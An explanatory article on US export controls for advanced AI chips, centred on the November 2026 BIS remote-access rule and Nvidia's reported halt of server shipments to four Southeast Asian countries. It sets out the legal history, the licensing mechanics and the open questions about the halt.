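# Nvidia's halt of AI server shipments to Southeast Asia in November 2026

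## US chip controls and offshore computing before November 2026

On 26 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had told the companies that build servers with its chips to stop shipping those servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A week earlier, a new export rule had taken effect from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a US licence to send advanced AI chips to those four countries or to Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. It also requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies from China or another country under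 a US arms embargo.

BIS justified the requirement for the five countries by the risk of diversion, the illegal onward transfer of chips to an unlicensed buyer or destination. The requirement for data centres has a longer history. For several years, US rules had made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best AI chips, at home or abroad, but had left them largely free to rent time on the same chips in other companies' data centres. That freedom goes back to a letter that a BIS official wrote in January 2009.

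### From chip designer to tenant

An AI server is a computer built around several AI chips. Nvidia designs the chips. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, fabricates the silicon, and a packaging firm joins it to memory. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then fits the chips into a machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and sells the machine. The buyer is often a cloud provider, a company that installs servers in a data centre and rents out their computing power. The company that rents this computing power to train or run an AI model is called the tenant. The tenant, which may be on another continent, uses the servers by remote access, sending programs and data over a network and getting results back without ever touching the hardware.

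Most of these steps are deals between separate companies, and in many of them neither party is American. For example, a Taiwanese assembler may sell to a Malaysian data centre that rents to a firm in Singapore. US law can still apply, because goods of American origin stay under US jurisdiction after they leave the country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction", and BIS cites the act as its authority in its chip rules, including *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the foreign direct product rule, US jurisdiction also covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Advanced AI chips generally meet that test, since the foundries depend on American design software and machinery. BIS has extended the rule more than once. Covington's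 *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes an extension to further non-American goods in December 2024. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the version for advanced chips now applies to destinations worldwide, and that the November rule left this in place.

The regulations cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If Dell sends a server from Texas to Malaysia, that is an export. If an assembler sends one from Taiwan to Malaysia, that is a reexport, because the server moves from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian buyer then passes the server to another company in Malaysia, or puts it to a different use there, that can be an in-country transfer.

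Sharing knowledge can also count as an export. In training slides, the chip industry association SEMI (2026) defines a "deemed export" as the disclosure of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, and lists computer access as one way this can happen. But the rule controls know-how. A tenant who runs a program on a distant chip gets the chip's output and learns nothing about how to build one, which is why renting could fall outside rules that already covered webinars and factory tours.

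A licence is permission from BIS for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The regulations list items by code (3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them) and sort countries into groups. Country Group D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo. China is in this group, and Morrison Foerster notes that it includes Hong Kong for export purposes. Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way. Here, a "Chinese-headquartered company" is one that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or Macau, wherever it operates.

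An export that requires a licence may still be approved. BIS reviews some applications case by case. It reviews others with a presumption of denial, and few sellers will apply for those licences.

### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

On 13 January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion on cloud computing and grid computing, which pools scattered machines over the internet (BIS, 2009). Its main conclusion was that selling computing capacity is a service outside the export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

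It followed that the provider is not the exporter of whatever the customer computes, since the customer gets the benefit of taking the results abroad. The provider also does not have to ask about a customer's nationality. But Pratt noted that sending the customer controlled software, or manuals that are not public, is an export like any other. A separate provision also forbids Americans to perform any service, export or not, that they know will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. In these regulations, "know" includes being aware of a high probability.

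One of Pratt's answers went beyond the enquirer's basic question to address computers exported under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even over a network. Pratt held that this restriction made sense only where one could tell which computer a person was using. It therefore did not apply where a cloud spread work over many computers at once and nobody could single one out.

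The second opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (13 November 2014), answered a September inquiry by applying the same reasoning to online stores where customers use an application in the cloud without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to an American server and receives processed data back, so no software leaves the country. BIS acknowledged that some technology might be exported in the process. It applied the conclusion about software even to foreign government users who would have needed a licence to receive a copy of the program.

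These letters came from one division and addressed the facts that enquirers had described, and Pratt warned in 2009 that different facts could bring different obligations. Companies still relied on the letters. The trade lawyer Wise (2026) writes that for nearly twenty years cloud companies based their compliance work on the understanding that computing power is not an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could, in practice, give remote access to customers in places to which shipping the same equipment would have needed a licence.

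### Chip controls by country, then by headquarters

The gap mattered little while the chips were easy to buy. That changed on 7 October 2022, when BIS imposed China-wide controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS later said in a press release that the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage.

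A year later BIS tightened the controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule kept the licence requirement for all of China, and BIS presented the revision as closing loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). The important change for Southeast Asia was that sellers now needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company operated elsewhere.

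After November 2023, a Chinese internet group's data-centre subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to receive advanced chips. A locally owned data-centre company did not, because Malaysia was not among the countries for which BIS required one. The local company could then rent the chips to the subsidiary or its parent in Beijing, because the 2023 rule did not change the 2009 opinion.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and a year of doubt

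In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a far broader scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with stricter terms for some tiers of countries than for others. It would also have controlled exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

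The scheme used the US measure of a chip's computing power, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, one exception to the scheme required sellers to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, or about two hundred H200s. The buyer had to certify that it met the exception's terms. Data-centre operators could also seek a standing approval, including a "universal" kind for companies from favoured countries.

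In May 2025 the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and US allies, announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The text remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026, when the new rule rescinded most of it.

The announcement left unclear whether BIS was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies on the more powerful class of chips. The Diffusion Rule had moved that part of the requirement into the same section as the new worldwide requirement, which BIS was not enforcing. BIS published no clear answer for about a year.

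On 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS confirmed that the advanced-chip licence requirement for entities headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country still applied to every destination outside the United States. The requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, treats the guidance as settling a real ambiguity and advises exporters to trace the ultimate ownership of their customers. BIS also told genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules that, "until further notice", they need not stop using or servicing the chips they had.

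It is uncertain how many chips had gone through in the meantime. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which a single anonymous source in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia's own part is also uncertain, because an official at the company told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for it, as the Commerce Department had already stated the requirement in a letter to Nvidia. Resellers further down the chain would not have learned of the requirement from that letter alone. Chinese companies abroad could rent chips, but on BIS's reading they could not lawfully buy them without a licence after November 2023. Some may have bought them anyway between May 2025 and May 2026, from sellers who believed, or chose to believe, that the requirement had lapsed.

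Tolomia also reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, complained that the guidance left another gap. McGuire argued that foundries such as TSMC no longer had to apply extra scrutiny to make sure they were not making advanced chips for Chinese shell companies. In November, BIS tightened the rules for foundries as well.

### H200 sales to China

On 15 January 2026 BIS loosened one control on chip exports to China. It had reviewed applications to send advanced chips there under a presumption of denial. The new rule moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review if they were going from the United States to a user in China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are not.

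An applicant must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave the country. Despite these conditions, BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

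BIS did not extend the easier review to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. It kept the presumption of denial for them and did not explain why. A Chinese company could therefore hope for a licence to install H200s in Shanghai but could expect a refusal for the same chips at its subsidiary in Malaysia.

The rule also addressed renting indirectly. An applicant must submit a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The buyer must screen its own customers so that no unauthorised party can use the chips over a network, a duty that Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) singles out for companies building data centres abroad. The 2009 opinion did not prevent this, because BIS was setting terms for the shipment of the hardware, including what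 the owner could do with it afterwards, and was not regulating the rental as an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Some members of Congress wanted to regulate the rental of offshore computing directly. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but not a customer in Shenzhen logging in to rented servers. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by the Republican representative Michael Lawler, would add remote access to that list throughout the existing law, making it subject to the same licensing powers and penalties.

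The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from a location other than the item's own. The definition includes negligent access, so not knowing who the customer was would be a weak defence, although the bill does not change the standard of intent for criminal liability. But it covers only uses that the Commerce Secretary determines could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Ordinary cloud customers would see no change until BIS wrote regulations under the new power, and the Secretary would have to keep committees in both chambers informed about any such plans.

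The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, three days before the H200 rule took effect. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are sponsoring a companion bill in the Senate. The House bill went to the Senate's banking committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August 2026. No later Senate vote is known, and the bill lapses if none comes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152* shows that the House passed an earlier version by voice vote in September 2024 and that the Senate sent it to the same committee the next day. That version never became law.

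In June 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries could get around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

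### What a Chinese company could do in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, a supplier needed a licence to ship Blackwell chips to China, and applications faced a presumption of denial. The same rule applied to shipments to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, as guidance issued on 31 May had made clear. But a Malaysian or Singaporean cloud provider with no Chinese parent could import the chips without a licence and rent any number of them to a Chinese company for training models, even in the same building that the company's subsidiary would have used.

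US law still restricted some rentals. Americans who provided the service were barred from knowingly assisting weapons programmes, and other prohibitions on particular users and military uses remained. There is disagreement about how wide the gap was. BIS made several assertions in the November rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese tenants, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions significant but contestable. Wiley's reading, that the earlier controls did not bar such rentals, fits the two opinions better.

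Renting also had disadvantages, since the owner of the chips could end the contract and the foreign government could change its policy. But the location of the chips makes little difference for training a model, and some Chinese companies came to rent abroad on a very large scale.

By August 2026 the Trump administration was preparing a rule on remote access in response. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described it as a cut-down Diffusion Rule that industry might see as early as September. BIS (2026) announced the rule in mid-November, saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, and that it would bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. Congress had still not given BIS power over remote access itself, and the rule does not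 claim any. Like the H200 conditions, it controls the hardware. A seller who knows that a data centre will supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies needs a licence before shipping the servers. Wiley read this as narrowing the 2009 position without overturning it. The rule made Nvidia and its server makers responsible for knowing who the data centres' tenants were.

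## The halt in shipments and what is known about it

BIS released the November rule on 16 November 2026, Washington time, and it took effect three days later. The Financial Times reported the halt on 26 November, citing unnamed people. As of early December, neither Nvidia nor any server maker is known to have publicly confirmed or denied the halt.

### The days before the report

Business in the region had begun to slow before the rule came out. On 13 November, when new American controls were still only a possibility, banking executives said lenders had slowed or stopped about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Some projects that later seemed to have been hurt by Nvidia's halt may already have been in trouble.

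Singapore's government was assessing the rule within hours of its release, according to CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said at an event on 16 November that Singapore and the United States had agreed to stay in contact about their investigations into suspected chip fraud. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reported that those investigations involve Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company.

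On 18 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was asking Washington to clarify the restrictions. The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects, but only after Washington had officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The rule took effect the next day. A deputy minister announced that same day a review of AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported that by 24 November officials were also preparing an advisory for data-centre operators about companies that the United States had blacklisted.

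### What the Financial Times reported

The Financial Times reported on Thursday 26 November, Thanksgiving in the United States, that Nvidia had ordered the firms that assemble its servers to halt deliveries to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to the report, Dell, Supermicro and other partners then told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. Reuters summarised the report the same day in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

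The paper cited three people familiar with the matter, who said Nvidia and its partners were still working out what the new controls required of them. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. Nobody has published the instruction or a message from a server maker to a buyer. It is also not public whether the three people worked for Nvidia, a server maker, a buyer or a lender, so outsiders cannot tell how close they were to the decision.

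Nvidia declined to comment, according to *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), TechSpot's longer account of the Financial Times report. Dell, Supermicro, TikTok's Chinese parent ByteDance and the Singapore cloud company Aolani did not respond. The disruption had put in doubt Aolani's plan to rent chips to ByteDance. Reuters also contacted Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro outside business hours, and they did not immediately reply.

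Many outlets carried the news, but they were repeating one Financial Times report, which Reuters and the AFP story in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) both cite. Their accounts differ on the halt's scope. Reuters referred to servers containing Nvidia's chips, and TechSpot to machines built around its most advanced AI chips. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, added that "other server manufacturers" besides Dell and Supermicro had received the instruction to stop shipments, but the story's summary does not name them.

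### From 27 November to early December

The first official reaction came from Singapore on Friday 27 November. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, said at a conference that Singapore had not confirmed the reports (Lim, 2026, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*). He added, "We are in the process of engaging our businesses". He did not deny the reports or indicate that the government knew more than the newspapers did.

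Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro had made no public statement by that evening, according to Prior (2026) in *Dell's (NYSE: DELL) Record $132 Billion AI Backlog*. Prior suggested that investors watch for a licensing decision from Washington on Monday 30 November that might reopen shipments, but no such decision is known.

On 1 December Malaysia's government asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that Johari told parliament the country needed customer records to stop illegal re-exports to China. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper customer records. If so, the Malaysian government probably could not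 have listed the buyers whose servers had failed to arrive.

As of early December, Nvidia is not publicly known to have resumed shipments, even partially, or to have extended the halt to more countries. BIS is not known to have commented.

### What is still unknown

There is no published figure for the number or value of the servers that Nvidia held back. Nvidia's revenue from the region would be a poor guide, because some of the sales it books through Singapore belong partly to other markets. It is also unclear when the halt began. Nvidia could have given the instruction on any day up to 26 November, possibly before the rule took effect. It is not known whether the instruction was in writing. A written instruction would probably state which products and customers it covered and whether it had an end date, while phone calls might have left each server maker to work that out for itself.

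It matters whether the halt reached American cloud companies with data centres in the region, because the country licence requirement (the part of the rule that covers the five countries) exempts them. Summaries of the Financial Times report refer to buyers in the four countries and make no exception for American ones. Nvidia may have stopped shipments to all buyers, the three people may have known only about local buyers, or the summaries may have left the exception out.

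A smaller puzzle is why the Financial Times did not report a halt in shipments to Brazil. Brazil is on the same list as the four Southeast Asian countries, so a seller that stopped shipments because it had no licences would have had to stop those to Brazil too. Perhaps Nvidia did stop them, and the newspaper's sources, who may have worked in Asia, did not know or did not mention it. Nvidia may also have had few Brazilian orders due for delivery that week.

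It is also unclear what will happen to servers already in the region. The licence requirement covers transfers within a country as well as imports, so a distributor in Malaysia may be unable to hand over machines that arrived before 19 November. The reports discuss shipments to the four countries but do not address servers already there.

### Why Nvidia might have stopped every order

Under a licence requirement, a seller could in principle ship the orders that need no licence and apply for licences for the rest. Neither Nvidia nor BIS has publicly explained why Nvidia would stop all shipments. The only sourced explanation, from the Financial Times, is that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply; any other explanation is inference.

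Almost nobody probably had a licence yet, because the rule had been in force for only a week when the report appeared. If so, the law already required roughly the same halt for Malaysian or Thai buyers without an American parent, and Nvidia's instruction would have changed little for them.

The choice of countries supports this, since Nvidia seems to have followed the rule's list. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, also from three unnamed people, that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of approved buyers in Asia after tougher compliance checks. The checks focused on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, which The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* describes as the places that had appeared most often in recent diversion cases. If Nvidia had based the November halt on its own view of where chips are diverted, it would probably have included Japan. Instead, the halt left out Japan, which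 is not among the rule's five countries, and covered Thailand and Indonesia, which the July accounts do not mention.

This does not explain why the instruction came from Nvidia, since Dell and Supermicro have their own legal duty not to ship without a licence and could have stopped on their own. But Nvidia sells through many server makers, some of them outside the United States, and they might have interpreted a new and complicated rule differently. If one had kept shipping, Nvidia would have faced questions about it. Because Nvidia supplies the chips, it can also make them all stop at once.

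Nvidia may also have been unable to tell which orders were safe, because even an order for an American-owned data centre can need a licence, depending on who the tenants are. The white list may not have settled this, because Nvidia's review of its Asian customers a few months earlier was meant to keep the chips themselves out of China. More than half of the customers failed the first review, most notably the "neo-clouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. (Reuters could not verify that report.) But a company could have passed and still have had a Chinese tenant, since renting to one was generally lawful at the time. If the review did not cover tenants, Nvidia would have had to go back to its approved customers and ask about them.

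Cloud providers in the region complained that they did not know how to meet the new requirements. TechSpot reports that those already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. "There's this new rule but no guidance on execution," an executive at one provider told the Financial Times, adding that no one knew how to apply. The executive was speaking as a chip buyer, so the remark is only indirect evidence about Nvidia. Still, a seller that needs answers from its customers to clear their orders would have trouble doing so while they were this confused.

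Fear of punishment probably made Nvidia and its partners more cautious about doubtful orders. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported that Singapore was already investigating in March 2025 whether Dell and Supermicro servers sent to Malaysia had contained Nvidia chips barred from China. In March 2026, according to The Next Web, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two employees. Nvidia was also just emerging from a scandal over which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly lost his job. TechSpot writes that many people had hoped for less strict enforcement after the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, but that the Financial Times' sources saw little sign that Nvidia would hold back from applying the rules. It is hard to say how much this caution contributed to the halt, because Nvidia would have had to stop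 most unlicensed shipments anyway.

Stopping shipments may also have cost the larger companies fairly little. Dell booked $60.2 billion of AI orders in the quarter it reported on 24 November and had a backlog of $132.3 billion. Prior concludes that a delay in one region would push Dell's revenue into later quarters without eliminating all of it. With a backlog that large, a server maker could perhaps send some of the held machines elsewhere, although no source reports that Dell or Supermicro has done so. A smaller company is less able to absorb a delay, and Prior considers Supermicro more exposed than Dell if the freeze lasts.

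How Nvidia treated American-owned buyers would help to distinguish between these explanations. If Nvidia kept shipping to them, it was probably doing little more than obeying the country licence requirement. If it stopped those shipments too, the missing country licences cannot be the reason, and doubts about tenants or a general fear of making a mistake become more likely.

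## The licence requirement for chips sent to five countries

BIS filed the November rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026. It took effect three days later, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Companies and governments may send comments until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then change the rule, but sellers must obey it in the meantime.

BIS did not ask for comments beforehand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the department as rushing the 132-page rule into place and notes that agencies often reserve the "interim final" form for emergencies. In export control, the form is weak evidence of urgency because the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS skip prior comment on routine changes too. Ten days earlier, BIS had skipped it for the *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of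 End-User Controls* (2026), which only kept another rule on hold for two more months.

BIS normally drafts its own regulations, but it announced that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security and foreign-policy staff. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The government has not publicly explained the arrangement. It could matter to sellers because the contacts BIS lists for questions are its own officials, who may have to interpret a text that others wrote.

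Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia days before. The scandal may have sped up the rule or made it stricter, but it can't have prompted it, because the administration was already preparing a rule on remote access in August.

Besides imposing two licence requirements, the November rule changes the duties of chip factories and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips.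 Those places now include the five countries, so a small chip designer in Singapore may find it harder to get its products made. In place of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the older licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which are broadly those that raise national-security or missile concerns or are under an arms embargo. For most other countries, a seller needs no licence because of the destination alone, but Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are the new exceptions.

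### The chips and the countries

The country licence requirement applies to advanced chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster appears to mean the same goods that it lists for the data-centre licence requirement. These are goods under codes 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and 4A090, plus some goods in other categories whose codes end in ".z". For example, a server with built-in encryption may be classified under an encryption code, with the suffix marking it as an AI machine. An ordinary web server without AI chips is not covered.

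A seller needs the licence to ship these goods to any of the five countries or to transfer them from one holder to another within those countries. BIS mentions no minimum quantity in its summary of the rule, so a seller needs a licence to supply one machine to a university in Bangkok, just as it does to supply a thousand to a cloud company.

The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Commerce could therefore list a country without consulting the State Department, which would then have to deal with that country's government. The summary describes no procedure for removing a country from the list.

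BIS gives diversion as its reason. In its summary it says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which might be true of many trading hubs. A few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable", a judgement about how much risk the United States will bear that would seem to need stronger evidence. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS offers no country-by-country account of the evidence for either description. An outsider can guess at the evidence for Singapore and Malaysia from the public investigations into where servers went, but Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. Without published criteria, governments have to guess how to get off the list or avoid being added to it.

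Bureaucracy Times also asks how much of the problem a licence can solve, compared with better enforcement of existing rules. Diversion was already illegal before 19 November, and a company willing to lie to Dell about where its servers would end up may also lie to BIS. But until November, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could usually import AI servers without US officials knowing beforehand, and investigators had to reconstruct the route afterwards. Now BIS gets the names of the buyer and end user before the machines leave, can ask other agencies about them, and can refuse the licence. This should work best against shell companies with no plausible use for the chips, and less well against a real data centre that quietly sells some of its machines after a year.

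### The exclusion for American companies

According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can apply to either the "ultimate consignee", the party abroad that finally receives the goods, or the "end user", the party that uses them. The two are often the same company, but a Malaysian landlord might take delivery of servers for an American cloud company that rents a hall in its building. On Morrison Foerster's wording, the exclusion would apply in that case because the end user is American.

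The exclusion carries a reporting duty. Stan writes that the American companies file monthly reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the goods, which would usually be the server maker. The law firm is more likely to be right on this point, but either way BIS gets a running record of the AI chips that American companies hold in the five countries.

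BIS gives no reason for the exclusion in its summary. One likely reason is that American parent companies are easy to investigate and punish. The exclusion also means that the largest American cloud companies don't need licences to equip their own data centres.

The exemption for American companies doesn't extend to companies from allied countries. A Japanese telecoms company can buy Nvidia servers for Osaka without a licence, but needs one to put the same servers in Jakarta. The rule is harder on a locally owned cloud provider in Malaysia, because its whole business may be inside the listed country. While it waits for a licence, an American competitor can take delivery and offer computing power to the same customers. The rule probably favours American cloud companies in Southeast Asia, though BIS may not have intended this.

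### Goods already on their way

Some servers were in transit when the rule took effect. BIS included what Morrison Foerster calls a conditional 30-day savings clause, which lets qualifying shipments finish their journey under the old rules. BIS has put such clauses in many earlier rules, usually to cover goods that were already aboard a carrier, or on the way to the port, under an actual order on the day the rule took effect. If the 30 days run from 19 November, the window closes on 19 December.

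The clause is therefore narrow. A server in a container off Taiwan on 19 November could probably go on to Malaysia, but a finished server still in the factory that day could not, even if the buyer had paid for it months before. The licence requirement may have applied to a good deal of equipment already on order, because cloud companies order AI servers long in advance.

Under the BIS rule, data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days to obtain the new licences if they want to continue. A server maker with an unshipped order for Singapore got no grace period. Johnson, however, writes that the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. If some sellers or buyers misread the deadline in the same way, the halt will have been a greater shock to them.

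### One order from purchase to delivery

Suppose a cloud company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, orders 100 servers from Dell, each with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Dell first has to classify the machines, which is the easy part because the answer is the same for every customer and Nvidia can supply the figures for its chips. Under the definition in force since 2023, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is classified under 3A090, and the H200 is far above that threshold.

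Next Dell must find out who ultimately owns the buyer. The company named on the purchase order may be a subsidiary of a Singapore holding company, which may itself have a parent elsewhere. If the ultimate parent is American, the exclusion applies. If it is Chinese, the 2023 licence requirement applies and Dell can expect a refusal. Quartz (2026) reported in May that BIS was promising to enforce that requirement "rigorously". If the ultimate parent is from any other country, including Malaysia, Dell needs a country licence.

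BIS also tells exporters to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China and the other D:5 countries or Macau. A Chinese investor with a fifth of the shares would not make the Johor company Chinese-headquartered, but Dell would still want to know about the investor. BIS has suspended its Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027. The rule would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they hold at least half the shares. If the suspension ends on schedule, sellers will have to look for blacklisted owners as well as foreign headquarters.

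Dell must then establish who will use the servers. If the Johor company is a reseller, Dell has to check who owns the end user as well. If it runs a data centre, Dell needs to ask who the tenants are, because significant sales of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies would also trigger the data-centre licence requirement. A server maker can do little to verify the answers. It can read contracts and visit the site, but if the data centre is still under construction, the tenants may not have signed anything yet.

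Dell could now ship to an American buyer and report the shipment, but it has to apply for a licence to supply the Johor company. The exporter normally submits the application when goods leave the United States. If a factory in Taiwan ships them to Malaysia, the reexporter applies, so a Taiwanese assembler may have to deal with BIS itself. The buyer supplies much of the information but needn't be the applicant. Nvidia often won't be the applicant either, if it only sold chips to a server maker in a country where they need no licence. But US rules also forbid a company to supply goods when it knows that a violation is about to follow, so Nvidia still has reason to care about the later sale.

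Applicants file through SNAP-R, a BIS website, and can follow their case on another called STELA. BIS estimates that the application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. This estimate is unlikely to include the time needed to find out who owns a chain of holding companies.

If BIS grants the licence, Dell may ship only to the parties and for the use that the licence describes, and under any conditions BIS attaches. These could resemble the requirement in the January Federal Register rule that Chinese buyers of H200s screen their own customers. A similar condition for Johor would require the data centre to check its tenants for as long as it uses the servers.

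### The wait and the penalties

BIS promises case-by-case review for data-centre licences in the rule's introduction, but the passage on the five countries gives no review standard. That standard will decide much of the requirement's effect. If officials start from a presumption of approval, the requirement mainly adds a delay and a background check. If they weigh each case without a presumption, a lender can't know whether a half-built data centre will ever get its servers.

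Under long-standing procedure, BIS sends applications to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to give their views. The government is supposed to reach a decision within 90 days, but time the applicant spends answering questions doesn't count, so the wait can be longer.

Recent experience with licences is discouraging, though the evidence comes from sales to China. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites an August survey by the US-China Business Council and describes long delays in getting those licences. Among the affected firms, 82 per cent said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the orders stuck in review. The council's members do business in China, so it has an interest in looser controls. BIS handles both kinds of application, but it may well examine a sale to China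 more slowly than one to Malaysia.

The new requirement could add a lot to BIS's work. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year from its January rule on chips for China. Malaysia alone had 117 approved data-centre projects in November. Some of them are American-owned and some may never use AI chips, but a single project can place many orders, and the requirement also covers four other countries. Both parties in Congress already wanted to change how BIS handles licences. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* (Bennet, 2026) describes a June bill on the bureau's licence administration that would, among other things, set up technical advisory committees. Even if the bill passed soon, it would come too late for servers that were due in November.

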